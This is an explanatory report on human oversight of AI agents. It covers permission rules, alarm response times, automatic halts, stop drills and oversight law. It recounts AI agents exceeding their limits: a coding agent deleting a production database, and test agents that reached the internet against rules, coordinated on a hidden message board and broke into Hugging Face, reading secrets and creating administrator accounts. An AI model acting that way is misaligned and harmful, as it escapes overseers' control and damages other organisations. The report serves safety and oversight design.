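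People under pressure to get work done tend to widen an agent's permission boundaries. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 16 of 21 production agent systems let users configure such boundaries, but none of the 21 offered a principled way to narrow permissions again after a user had widened them. They attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production during a development task.

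### Standing rules

A standing rule sets in advance how the harness handles a kind of action, usually "allow", "ask" or "never". The harness can apply it the same way on the thousandth action as on the first, but it is hard to choose a rule that fits cases nobody has seen yet. Developers tend to choose broad rules. Auto mode ignores rules such as "any Python command" because they would let almost anything bypass the classifier.

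*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people without a software background do better when they write their own rules. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

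Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group first set one rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Asked about every action | Model screened first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
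| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent, including setting rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that saw everything. The 14.5-point difference from the screened group was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

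Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules let through only 15. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the action came up. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked both unrequested reads of bank transactions and messages without affecting any necessary action, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" there too.

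These results also suggest that, contrary to a simple account of alarm fatigue, making prompts fewer and more relevant isn't enough to make people read them carefully. The screening model forwarded all seven unrequested actions and only three necessary ones, so 70% of that group's prompts deserved a refusal, compared with 39% for people who saw everything. Yet the screened group didn't block more. Participants saw at most 18 prompts, so few can have tired of them, and the study can't show what happens over weeks of use.

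The participants had nothing of their own at stake. Yan also recruited some of the third group separately after the random assignment, though the result was similar without those people. The study can't show why people with their own rules approved more, but they may have assumed that anything their rules let through to a prompt was acceptable.

Plain-language rules also need software to match each tool to a category. Yan's prototype used a language model for this. In a simulation of "never" rules, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have covered and stopped 4% that it should not have. A fixed rule on a named command or database avoids such errors, but the person writing it needs to know what the command does.

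*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys commercial agents and 21 research proposals. Users of the commercial agents often have to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they can barely inspect or control. These products do let users change their rules later, which few of the research proposals allow. Someone who sets a bad rule on the first day needs a way to find and narrow it.

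### Approving a plan

An agent can also present its whole plan before it starts. The person can then judge the steps together and answer once instead of responding to a series of prompts. In Anthropic's data, people reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they engage more with plans.

That comparison doesn't show that people catch more dangers in plans. A user may reject a plan because it would take too long or uses the wrong library. Changing direction is also easy before the work starts, while refusing a command mid-task may leave the agent stuck. Anthropic planted dangerous commands and counted how many people refused them, but nobody has yet done the same with plans.

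A plan is also the agent's own description of what it will do. For the test accounts, it might be "find accounts with 'test' in the name or e-mail address, then delete them". An engineer could reasonably approve this, because nobody knows yet that three of the accounts have paid orders. The harness should apply the approval only to what the plan specified, and request approval again when an action goes beyond the plan or the facts change. If the approved plan was to "delete unused accounts", any account with a recent order would trigger a new request.

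### Limits on the number of prompts

A limit on prompts treats attention as something that runs out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then gets worse:

> chance of a correct answer to a dangerous request = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − C), but never below 0.2

At C = 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions after 35 requests, 50% after 50, and the floor of 20% after 65. Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions and varied how many went to the reviewer. Dangerous actions ran without review when too few were sent, but sending too many tired the reviewer, who then missed more dangerous actions.

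| Requests before fatigue (C) | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best share is below 100% because the model assumes fatigue, so the simulation can't show that real reviewers behave this way. Its percentages also don't apply to everyday work, since two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's own labels, compared with two in 1,000 in the earlier example. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangers from the start. If people catch 17% of dangers at first and 5% later, a limit can at best keep them at 17%.

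A limit also requires a rule for the actions that exceed it. If the harness runs them without review, an agent that makes many doubtful requests early in the day can use up the allowance, and a dangerous request later on will run unreviewed. Refusing the excess actions or holding them for a fresh reviewer avoids this but delays the work.

### The case for friction

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that making oversight easier can make it worse. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared when they have to step in. An engineer who has let an agent manage the customer database for a year may no longer know it well enough to recognise a bad deletion.

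They also describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work and train the agent on them, it learns to write more such summaries, which people scrutinise even less.

Their remedies make the reviewer do some of the thinking. The reviewer might write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. At a high-stakes step, they might have to state what assumption their approval depends on. Organisations would rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and have people regularly do the underlying task without AI. They would also plant known errors in the agent's work to check whether reviewers find them.

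This position paper doesn't test whether these measures raise the catch rate for agents' actions. Much of its evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, or from people's own accounts of losing concentration. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them work harder, and that tracking how long reviewers take is a form of workplace surveillance.

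Still, they don't ask for more prompts. Their list includes batch review of related actions, automated checks for anything that needs no judgement, and clear limits within which an agent may act alone. Like Turan, they treat an expert's attention as scarce. The case for fewer prompts is about how often the harness prompts a person, and theirs is about what the person has to do when prompted, so the two disagree less than it first appears.

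Friction works only when alarms are few. Suppose each alarm asks the engineer a question that takes 30 seconds to answer properly. At 52 alarms per 1,000 actions, the engineer spends 26 minutes answering, nearly all of it on harmless actions, and will soon type anything to dismiss the question. At seven alarms, answering takes about three and a half minutes, and one alarm in four is real.

Planted errors fit this arrangement well. If the harness adds two fake dangerous requests to those seven alarms, about 43% of what the engineer sees deserves a refusal, up from 27%. The fakes also measure the catch rate, which ordinary approvals can't do. Measuring it takes time, because a reviewer who refuses 10 of 20 fakes could have a true catch rate from about 30% to 70%. The harness must also keep approved fakes from running, as Anthropic did by changing only the text on the screen. If the fakes all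 look alike, reviewers will learn to spot them instead of real dangers.

The conflict over practice is harder to remove. In auto mode, a developer may make no permission decisions for days and then get a request because the classifier has blocked the agent three times in a row. The developer then has to judge an unusual case with little recent knowledge of what the agent has been doing, which is the situation Bainbridge described. Bringing back the old prompts wouldn't help much, because people who approve 97% of them, often without reading, get little practice. People have to get practice by doing some of the work themselves. An engineer who cleans up the customer database by hand once a month may learn that an account with "test" in its name belongs to a customer called Testa, and can use that knowledge the next time the agent asks for permission.

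## Alarms that are answered too late

An engineer who reads an alarm carefully and answers it correctly may still be too late to stop an agent from deleting customer accounts. Better wording and fewer false alarms help only if the engineer answers in time, and how much time there is depends on what the agent is doing.

### Where the time goes

Response time has six parts:

1. Detecting: a rule, a monitor or the agent itself registers the problem.
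2. Delivering: the alarm reaches a screen or phone.
3. Noticing: the person looks at it.
4. Understanding: the person works out what is happening.
5. Deciding: the person chooses what to do, which may include finding someone who is allowed to do it.
6. Taking effect: the harness accepts the answer and ends whatever is running.

An alarm can prevent a particular harm only if

> detecting + delivering + noticing + understanding + deciding + taking effect < time to irreversible harm

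with both sides measured from the start of the problem. A failure in any one part is enough. When Summer Yue ordered her e-mail agent to stop, she had already noticed, understood and decided, but the order never took effect.

Suppose an agent is clearing out a table of 10,000 old customer records, and the company is legally required to keep them. The agent deletes 20 records every five seconds. A monitor sends the engineer a notice and lets the agent carry on. The engineer's answer takes effect after 60 seconds, divided here in a plausible way:

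| Part | Seconds | Records deleted by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 5 | 20 |
| Delivering | 5 | 40 |
| Noticing | 20 | 120 |
| Understanding | 15 | 180 |
| Deciding | 10 | 220 |
| Taking effect | 5 | 240 |

The company lost 240 records even though the engineer did everything right. At the same speed, the 40 test accounts from the earlier example would have disappeared after ten seconds, before the engineer had looked at the screen. If a clearer alarm let the engineer understand it in five seconds instead of 15, the company would keep only 40 more records. Even if understanding and deciding took no time, the other four parts would still take 35 seconds, and the company would lose 140 records.

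Delaying the point at which damage becomes irreversible is often easier than getting someone to respond to an alarm sooner. If last night's backup contains every record the agent deleted, the deletions become irreversible only when someone overwrites the backup, perhaps 30 days later. An engineer who reads the alarm the next morning can still restore the records.

To check whether an engineer can answer an alarm before harm occurs, a designer should use a slow response time, such as the 95th percentile, rather than the average. If the harm takes 60 seconds and the engineer takes about 60 on average, roughly half the answers will come too late. The designer should decide separately what happens when nobody answers.

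### Idle time or damage

If the harness holds the first deletion and sends an approval request, the agent waits the minute or so that the engineer still takes to respond, and no records are lost. If the monitor can recognise the problem only from the result of the first batch, pausing the agent at that point limits the loss to 20 records and saves the other 9,980. A non-blocking alarm would let the agent keep deleting records until the engineer responded.

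To compare the two, let q be the probability that the alarm is real, d the damage per second if it is real and the agent carries on, and w the cost per second of an idle agent. If the answer takes effect t seconds after the alarm, the expected losses are

> notice: q × d × t
>
> hold: w × t

Holding is better when q × d is greater than w. The time t cancels out because a slower engineer makes both options worse in the same proportion, so slowness is not a reason to prefer notices.

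Suppose an agent wrongly deletes four records a second and each costs $5 to reconstruct, so d is $20. If the idle agent and the delayed work cost two cents a second, or $72 an hour, holding is better whenever more than one alarm in 1,000 is real. Even for the poor monitor in the earlier false-alarm example, 3.5% of alarms are real, which is well above that threshold. For an agent writing drafts to a folder, where a mistake costs perhaps one cent a second to clean up, holding would cost more than it saves even if every alarm were real.

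The cancellation works only while both kinds of harm grow steadily. It fails for a payment due at noon, because holding the payment does almost no harm at 11:00 but a great deal at 12:01.

### How quickly drivers take back control

Nobody has measured these six parts for people supervising software agents. The nearest measurements come from cars that drive themselves part of the time and ask the driver to take over when they can't continue.

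*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving cars that keep their lane without driver input at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It uses the term "transition demand" for the car's request that the driver take over. It gives the car three kinds of response, each with a counterpart in an agent harness.

| Situation | What the car does | Counterpart for an agent |
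|---|---|---|
| Roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | Issues a transition demand and keeps driving | An alarm while the work continues |
| The driver doesn't respond, or the car has a severe fault | Performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as coming to a stop | An automatic halt |
| A collision is imminent | Acts at once to avoid or soften it | A block that doesn't wait for anyone |

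The regulation also shortens the noticing stage by requiring the car to switch off any film the driver is watching on its built-in display as soon as it issues the demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless the fault is severe.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take back control when nothing was urgent. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been busy with one. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds, and the automatic stop is meant for drivers who respond that late.

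In a 2013 experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning to take over from an automated car. Drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally handled the situation worse, so a fast response isn't necessarily a good one. A 2019 review of 129 studies, led by Bo Zhang, found that drivers took over more slowly if they were holding a device such as a phone, and faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. The second finding supports letting engineers practise on harmless alarms.

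These figures are probably optimistic for agents, because an engineer may have to find out which records the agent is deleting and why people need them, while a driver has to look at the road and grab the wheel.

A Volvo Cars experiment published by Trent Victor and colleagues in 2018 shows that a person can look at a danger and still not act. Participants spent about 30 minutes on a test track supervising a car that drove itself almost perfectly. Then the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their hands on the wheel, and explicit instructions about the system's limits didn't prevent the crashes. The researchers concluded that the drivers had not understood that they needed to act. An engineer who sees "DELETE" scroll past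 in a log may similarly assume that the harness will block the deletion if it matters.

In the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, almost the whole available time had gone before the alarm sounded. A test car run by Uber struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds:

| Time before impact | Event |
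|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detect her |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounds an alarm and starts to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the wheel |

For more than four seconds, the software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and it failed to predict her path. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to respond usefully. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also faulted Uber, which relied on operators to catch what the software missed, for doing too little about their complacency.

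### Waits of a few minutes

People who use agents at work face a milder version of the operator's problem, since most of the time nothing needs their attention. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 daily users at a large technology company about waits of 15 seconds to several minutes. One participant said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often stayed to watch for mistakes, and one had caught an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most found the agent's running record hard to follow, and one regularly missed the end of a run while watching for it.

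When users leave an agent to work alone, the noticing stage lengthens by an unpredictable amount. Eleven participants switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Some stayed away longer than they meant to. When they came back, they also had to work out again where the task stood, which lengthens the understanding stage.

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat next to the main one. It reads the agent's run and lists decisions the agent has made without asking, along with ideas worth exploring. The user can ask Sidecar questions, but it can't change the agent's work. In a test, 16 people built a web application and generated a video, with and without Sidecar. They spent less time away from the task and noticed gaps in their instructions when they used Sidecar. They also reported a higher mental workload with it, partly because they had to work out how its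 suggestions related to what the agent was doing.

A person who is already looking at the right window and knows what the agent has decided should respond faster to an alarm, but this is a guess, because neither task involved a dangerous action and the comparison was about attention and progress. The interviewees also wanted help that stayed in the background and never popped up. That is reasonable for suggestions but not for alarms about a deletion in progress. A harness could keep ordinary information in a side panel and use sounds and pop-ups only when a person needs to respond within seconds.

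### The alerts before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes one observation by staff and three alerts.

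| Date | Warning | Who dealt with it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board and agents were reaching the internet against the rules | An internal team | OpenAI describes no action to stop the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Incident responders and on-call staff | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
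| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after agents had overloaded a shared software service | Incident responders | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity on internal accounts | Incident responders | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

The responders had time to act, because the alert on 27 June came two weeks before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face. They found the source of the alert and even identified the message board. The failure was in the decision that followed, and OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. One possible explanation is that scanning a network looks normal in a test of hacking ability, so the responders had to judge whether the agents had gone too far rather than whether they were attacking anything.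 Heavy activity continued for another week, until the overloaded service failed late on 4 July.

On 5 July the responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They acted the same day, but they repaired the service without dealing with the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Yet an internal team had seen the board in May, and the June responders had traced it. The evaluations restarted on 7 July with the known weaknesses fixed. Agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July.

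OpenAI lists no alert during the attack. The alert came on 19 July, nearly eight days after an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server, and all of that delay was in detecting the attack. The agents went from one compromised server process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence connecting its agents to the attack until 20 July.

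The last alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. The stop took much longer to take full effect. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported all work with the main model's family shut down by 23 July. It then found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

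Some warnings never reached the alert system. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* summary according to which two employees had e-mailed executives months earlier about poor monitoring during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. The newspaper based this on unnamed workers and messages it had viewed.

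An outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found signs that the agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, he argues that catching this could have prevented the July attack. It might have, but OpenAI's staff caught other signs in late May and June, and the evaluation continued anyway.

### Halt first and ask afterwards

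In the deletion example, an automatic halt changes the order of the six parts. The monitor detects the problem after five seconds and the harness stops the agent five seconds later, when it has deleted 40 records instead of 240. The engineer then notices the alarm, understands the problem and decides what to do while the agent is idle. The halt should be an out-of-band pause, so that the run can continue if the alarm was false.

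Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that flags unusual behaviour as it happens and either halts the agent or passes the matter to a person. The report's contributors include staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities. They tie the strength of the monitoring to three factors:

- the stakes, such as whether the agent handles health or financial data
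- reversibility, with payments, deletions and sent messages as the irreversible cases
- affordances, meaning what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions

The first two factors correspond to the size of the loss and the time to irreversible harm. They suggest halting first wherever an action is both serious and impossible to undo. The third predicts how hard detection will be, because an agent that combines many tools can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. Partnership on AI therefore recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps.

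On 27 June a run continued because nobody had found sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI's monitoring now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

Two half-hours are still a long time for these agents. On 11 July, live Hugging Face credentials appeared on their message board 26 minutes after the first leak. The rule therefore works only if detection happens well before the harm begins. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered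 the page.

### Authority to stop the run

If the person who receives an alarm has to find a manager before acting, the search adds to the response time, and in the middle of the night it may take longer than any other step. OpenAI now lets paged responders end the affected experiments, and it plans to settle in advance who decides when to pause a run, isolate a system and restart it.

Stopping an agent and restarting it should require different permissions. An on-call engineer who doesn't know the customer database well enough to approve a deletion can still judge that the agent should wait until the database's owner is awake. Many people can have the power to stop an agent, because a mistaken stop usually wastes a few hours of work. But restarting it by mistake can repeat the original damage, so a restart should require a second opinion from someone who has seen the evidence.

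The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July had the authority to keep the evaluations closed, but the May and June observations hadn't reached them in a form that showed why they should. An alarm should therefore include earlier alarms about the same agents, what people concluded, and whether they left the question open. A line such as "27 June: same evaluation scanned the network; run allowed to continue" would take a few seconds to read.

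The stop control must also cover everything the alarm is about. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of work, type of agent or task. Without such a tool, the person with authority to stop an agent has to find its copies one at a time, and the copies not yet found keep working.

### Slowing irreversible actions

The company can slow the agent down instead of getting the engineer to respond faster. Suppose it can tolerate losing 20 records and the engineer needs 60 seconds to answer an alarm. The harness can then allow at most one deletion every three seconds. The job would take more than eight hours instead of 42 minutes, but there are less disruptive ways to give the engineer the same time.

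| Method | Records lost with a 60-second response | Time to finish 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at full speed and send a notice | 240 | 42 minutes |
| Delete one record every three seconds | 20 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Delete 20, wait 60 seconds, then continue at full speed | 20, if the first batch reveals the problem | 43 minutes |
| Mark records at full speed and delete each one an hour later | 0 | 1 hour 42 minutes |

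The trial batch in the third row adds almost no overhead, but it protects only against mistakes that show up immediately. If the company happens not to need any of the first 20 records, the wait ends without an alarm.

Delaying the permanent step is usually the best compromise. The agent finishes its work in 42 minutes and can move on, while the harness carries out the deletions later without the model. Nothing is lost if someone objects within the hour. A harness can also hold outgoing e-mail for ten minutes before sending it. Delay doesn't work for actions that need to happen quickly, or for reading a secret.

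### What a false halt costs

Most alarms are false, so most automatic halts will be unnecessary. The earlier monitor raises 52 alarms per 1,000 actions, so halting for a minute at each one would leave the agent idle for 52 minutes. The engineer would also have to answer all 52 alarms, and would soon release the agent without checking the alarm.

A second automatic check can remove much of this idle time. Suppose the check takes five seconds, clears 90% of the false halts and sends all the real ones to the engineer. The agent then waits about four minutes for the checks, and the engineer answers about seven requests instead of 52. Total idle time falls from 52 minutes to about 11.

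Checking an alarm can add to the damage if the agent keeps acting while the check runs. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay before braking because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve hard, but the car kept driving towards Herzberg during that second. Unlike a moving car, a software harness can usually hold the action until the check is finished, so the check delays the work but doesn't add to the damage.

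Halting can also be dangerous. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, which is why the United Nations definition refers to minimising risk and allows for stopping places such as the hard shoulder. An agent halted halfway through switching a website to a new server may leave the site offline, so an automatic halt, like one ordered by a person, may have to wait for a safe point. In the deletion job, the agent can halt safely between any two batches.

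Faster detection costs more. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring OpenAI requires for its most capable training runs takes roughly 20% extra computing. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. Either expense is hard to justify for an assistant that drafts meeting notes, but it could be worthwhile for one that can reach a production database.

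For the alert of 27 June, q × d looks much larger than w in retrospect. Stopping the run would have delayed an internal test. The run continued, and what followed was a break-in at another company, the rebuilding of a compromised group of servers and delays to OpenAI's own training runs. Given that much harm, pausing would have been worthwhile even if only a small share of such alerts were real. The responders in June didn't know how much harm would follow, though. OpenAI also has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so nobody outside the company can work out how many harmless runs a stricter rule would have halted.

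## Testing a stop control, and what the law requires

OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs behind the Hugging Face attack on 19 July 2026, and ten days later the company found a model version it still had to shut down. An organisation can find such gaps earlier by stopping its agents as a test when nothing is at risk.

The presence of a stop button doesn't prove that the harness will accept the command, end what is running and cancel what is waiting. A status message is little better as evidence, because it usually comes from the same harness. In Joshi's Ctrl-C trials, Crewroom recorded a command as aborted and then let it finish. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

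### A stop drill

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for network operators. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes and withdraws its permission halfway through, while a notification and an account update are still queued. Someone then independently checks what stopped. Tsipursky reports no results from such a drill. The steps below adapt the drill to the customer database and add several of the failures described earlier.

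1. Set up a test copy of the database with 400 invented accounts, and direct outgoing e-mail to a test inbox.
2. Give the agent its own login, which expires after two hours, and give its helpers the same limits.
3. Have the agent delete ten accounts every 15 seconds while two helpers work alongside it. Queue an e-mail for minute 20, schedule a job on another server for minute 30, and leave one approval request open.
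4. Let everything run to the end once without a stop. If the queued e-mail never arrives in this run, its absence in the drill will prove nothing.
5. Reset the system and start again. At minute five, with about half the accounts gone, ask the person who would normally be on call to stop the agent, using the control they would have in an emergency.
6. Try the agent's login from another machine, and click "allow" on the old approval request.
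7. Restart the harness and wait until minute 40, when every queued action is overdue.
8. Compare the agent's log with the records of the database, the mail server and the network.

The login has to remain valid for longer than the drill. If it expired at minute 10, a failed attempt to use it at minute 12 wouldn't show that the stop had revoked it.

| What to check | Evidence from outside the agent | Pass |
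|---|---|---|
| Running work | The database's own log | No deletion after the time limit |
| Access | A login attempt from another machine | Every system refuses it |
| Queued actions | The test inbox and the second server | Neither action happened |
| Helpers | Process lists and network traffic | No helper is running or contacting the model |
| Old approval | The database's log | Clicking "allow" changed nothing |
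| Restart | The same records, up to minute 40 | The work did not resume |
| Logs | Comparison with the outside records | Every action appears, with its true outcome and the name of the person who stopped the run |

The agent passes only if it meets every condition, because one working login or one helper that is still running can continue the damage. A reasonable exception is an instruction that another service has already accepted and the harness can't withdraw. In that case, the agent can still pass the drill if the harness reports the instruction and a person cancels it in time.

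The time limit depends on how much harm the organisation can tolerate. If the real job deletes four records a second and the organisation can tolerate losing 20, the last deletion must come within five seconds of the stop command.

One successful drill is weak evidence that a stop control works. If a fault appears in one stop out of ten, a single drill has a 90% chance of missing it, while 30 drills have only about a 4% chance. The stops should come at different moments, such as during a model request or a wait before a retry. Staff should also repeat the drills whenever the harness, the model or the agent's permissions change.

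The drill should also include an uncooperative agent. A tester can replace the model with a script that keeps proposing deletions after the stop. If the harness runs any of them, the stop works only if the model complies with it.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for a similar "stand-down drill" with agents working as a team. It cites METR's finding that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the Hugging Face attack. A drill with one agent can't show whether another will pick up its work. To test that, the agent could, shortly before the stop, post an unfinished task where the other agents can read it.

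### A planted request for the reviewer

Tsipursky also suggests hiding a hostile instruction in a document the agent must summarise, to check that the agent treats the instruction as data. The people who approve the agent's actions need testing too, because Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven planted dangerous commands.

The harness can mix planted requests into a reviewer's ordinary work over several weeks. As with Anthropic's, only the text on the screen is dangerous. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when. Some planted requests should arrive late in a shift, and each should have a harmless counterpart that looks equally alarming, so that nobody can pass by refusing everything.

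If the reviewers refuse all 20 planted requests, their true catch rate is probably at least 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, they would have to refuse 59 in a row. Few individual reviewers will see that many planted requests, so an organisation may have to pool the results of a whole team, which can hide one careless member.

The pass mark should depend on the possible loss. If reviewers score below it on permanent deletions, the organisation can rewrite the alarm and test again, or take away the agent's permission to delete. Leaving the approval step unchanged would lead people to trust a check that had just failed.

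### Pulling the plug

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC advises organisations to ensure they can always "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. This may take more than ending the agent's process. The NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the link between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

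Each of these cuts stops something different:

- Ending the process stops the harness, but commands it launched may survive.
- Cutting the network keeps those commands from reaching other systems. A database server that has already received a deletion will still carry it out.
- Cutting the link to the model deprives the agent of its next action. It also halts every other agent that uses the same link, including copies nobody has found yet, but a deletion script that is already running doesn't need the model.

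An organisation therefore needs all three for a serious incident, and a drill should test each separately. The stop command and the logs need a route that still works after the network is cut. Otherwise the engineer can't see what the agent is doing or cancel its jobs on other machines.

Several of the NCSC's other recommendations make a stop easier. If each agent has its own identity, an engineer can revoke its access without locking out colleagues. Short-lived credentials expire even if nobody notices a problem. Logs that nobody can alter give engineers a reliable record to check in a drill. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are watching, and moving to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective.

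At the highest level of the NCSC's scale for network restrictions, the agent has no outside network access and uses a locally hosted model. The organisation can't stop the agent by cutting an external connection to the model, so it has to build a cut-off on its own model server. The NCSC's advice is not legally binding.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The high-risk category includes software for screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness or managing critical infrastructure, so it would cover an agent that ranks job applicants. It probably would not cover an agent that clears test accounts from a customer database.

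Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

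Requiring a halt "in a safe state" is stricter than requiring only a stop, because the system may have to reach a safe point in its work before it halts. Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt and doesn't require drills. The duty concerning automation bias is weaker still, because a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still approve a dangerous command. Planting a dangerous request would test whether awareness makes any difference.

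These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force on 27 July. The amendment postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

### Two bills in the US Congress

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July. It would cover companies that offer an AI system to others, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and used computing power worth more than $100 million to develop it. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to keep the ability to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the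 system down.

Congressman Lieu's office lists throttling among the abilities that developers would have to maintain. However, the bill only requires the department to consider mandating throttling, along with other gradual measures such as disabling one capability and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version.

The department could order a company to act after a "covered incident". These incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, operating data or an inspection.

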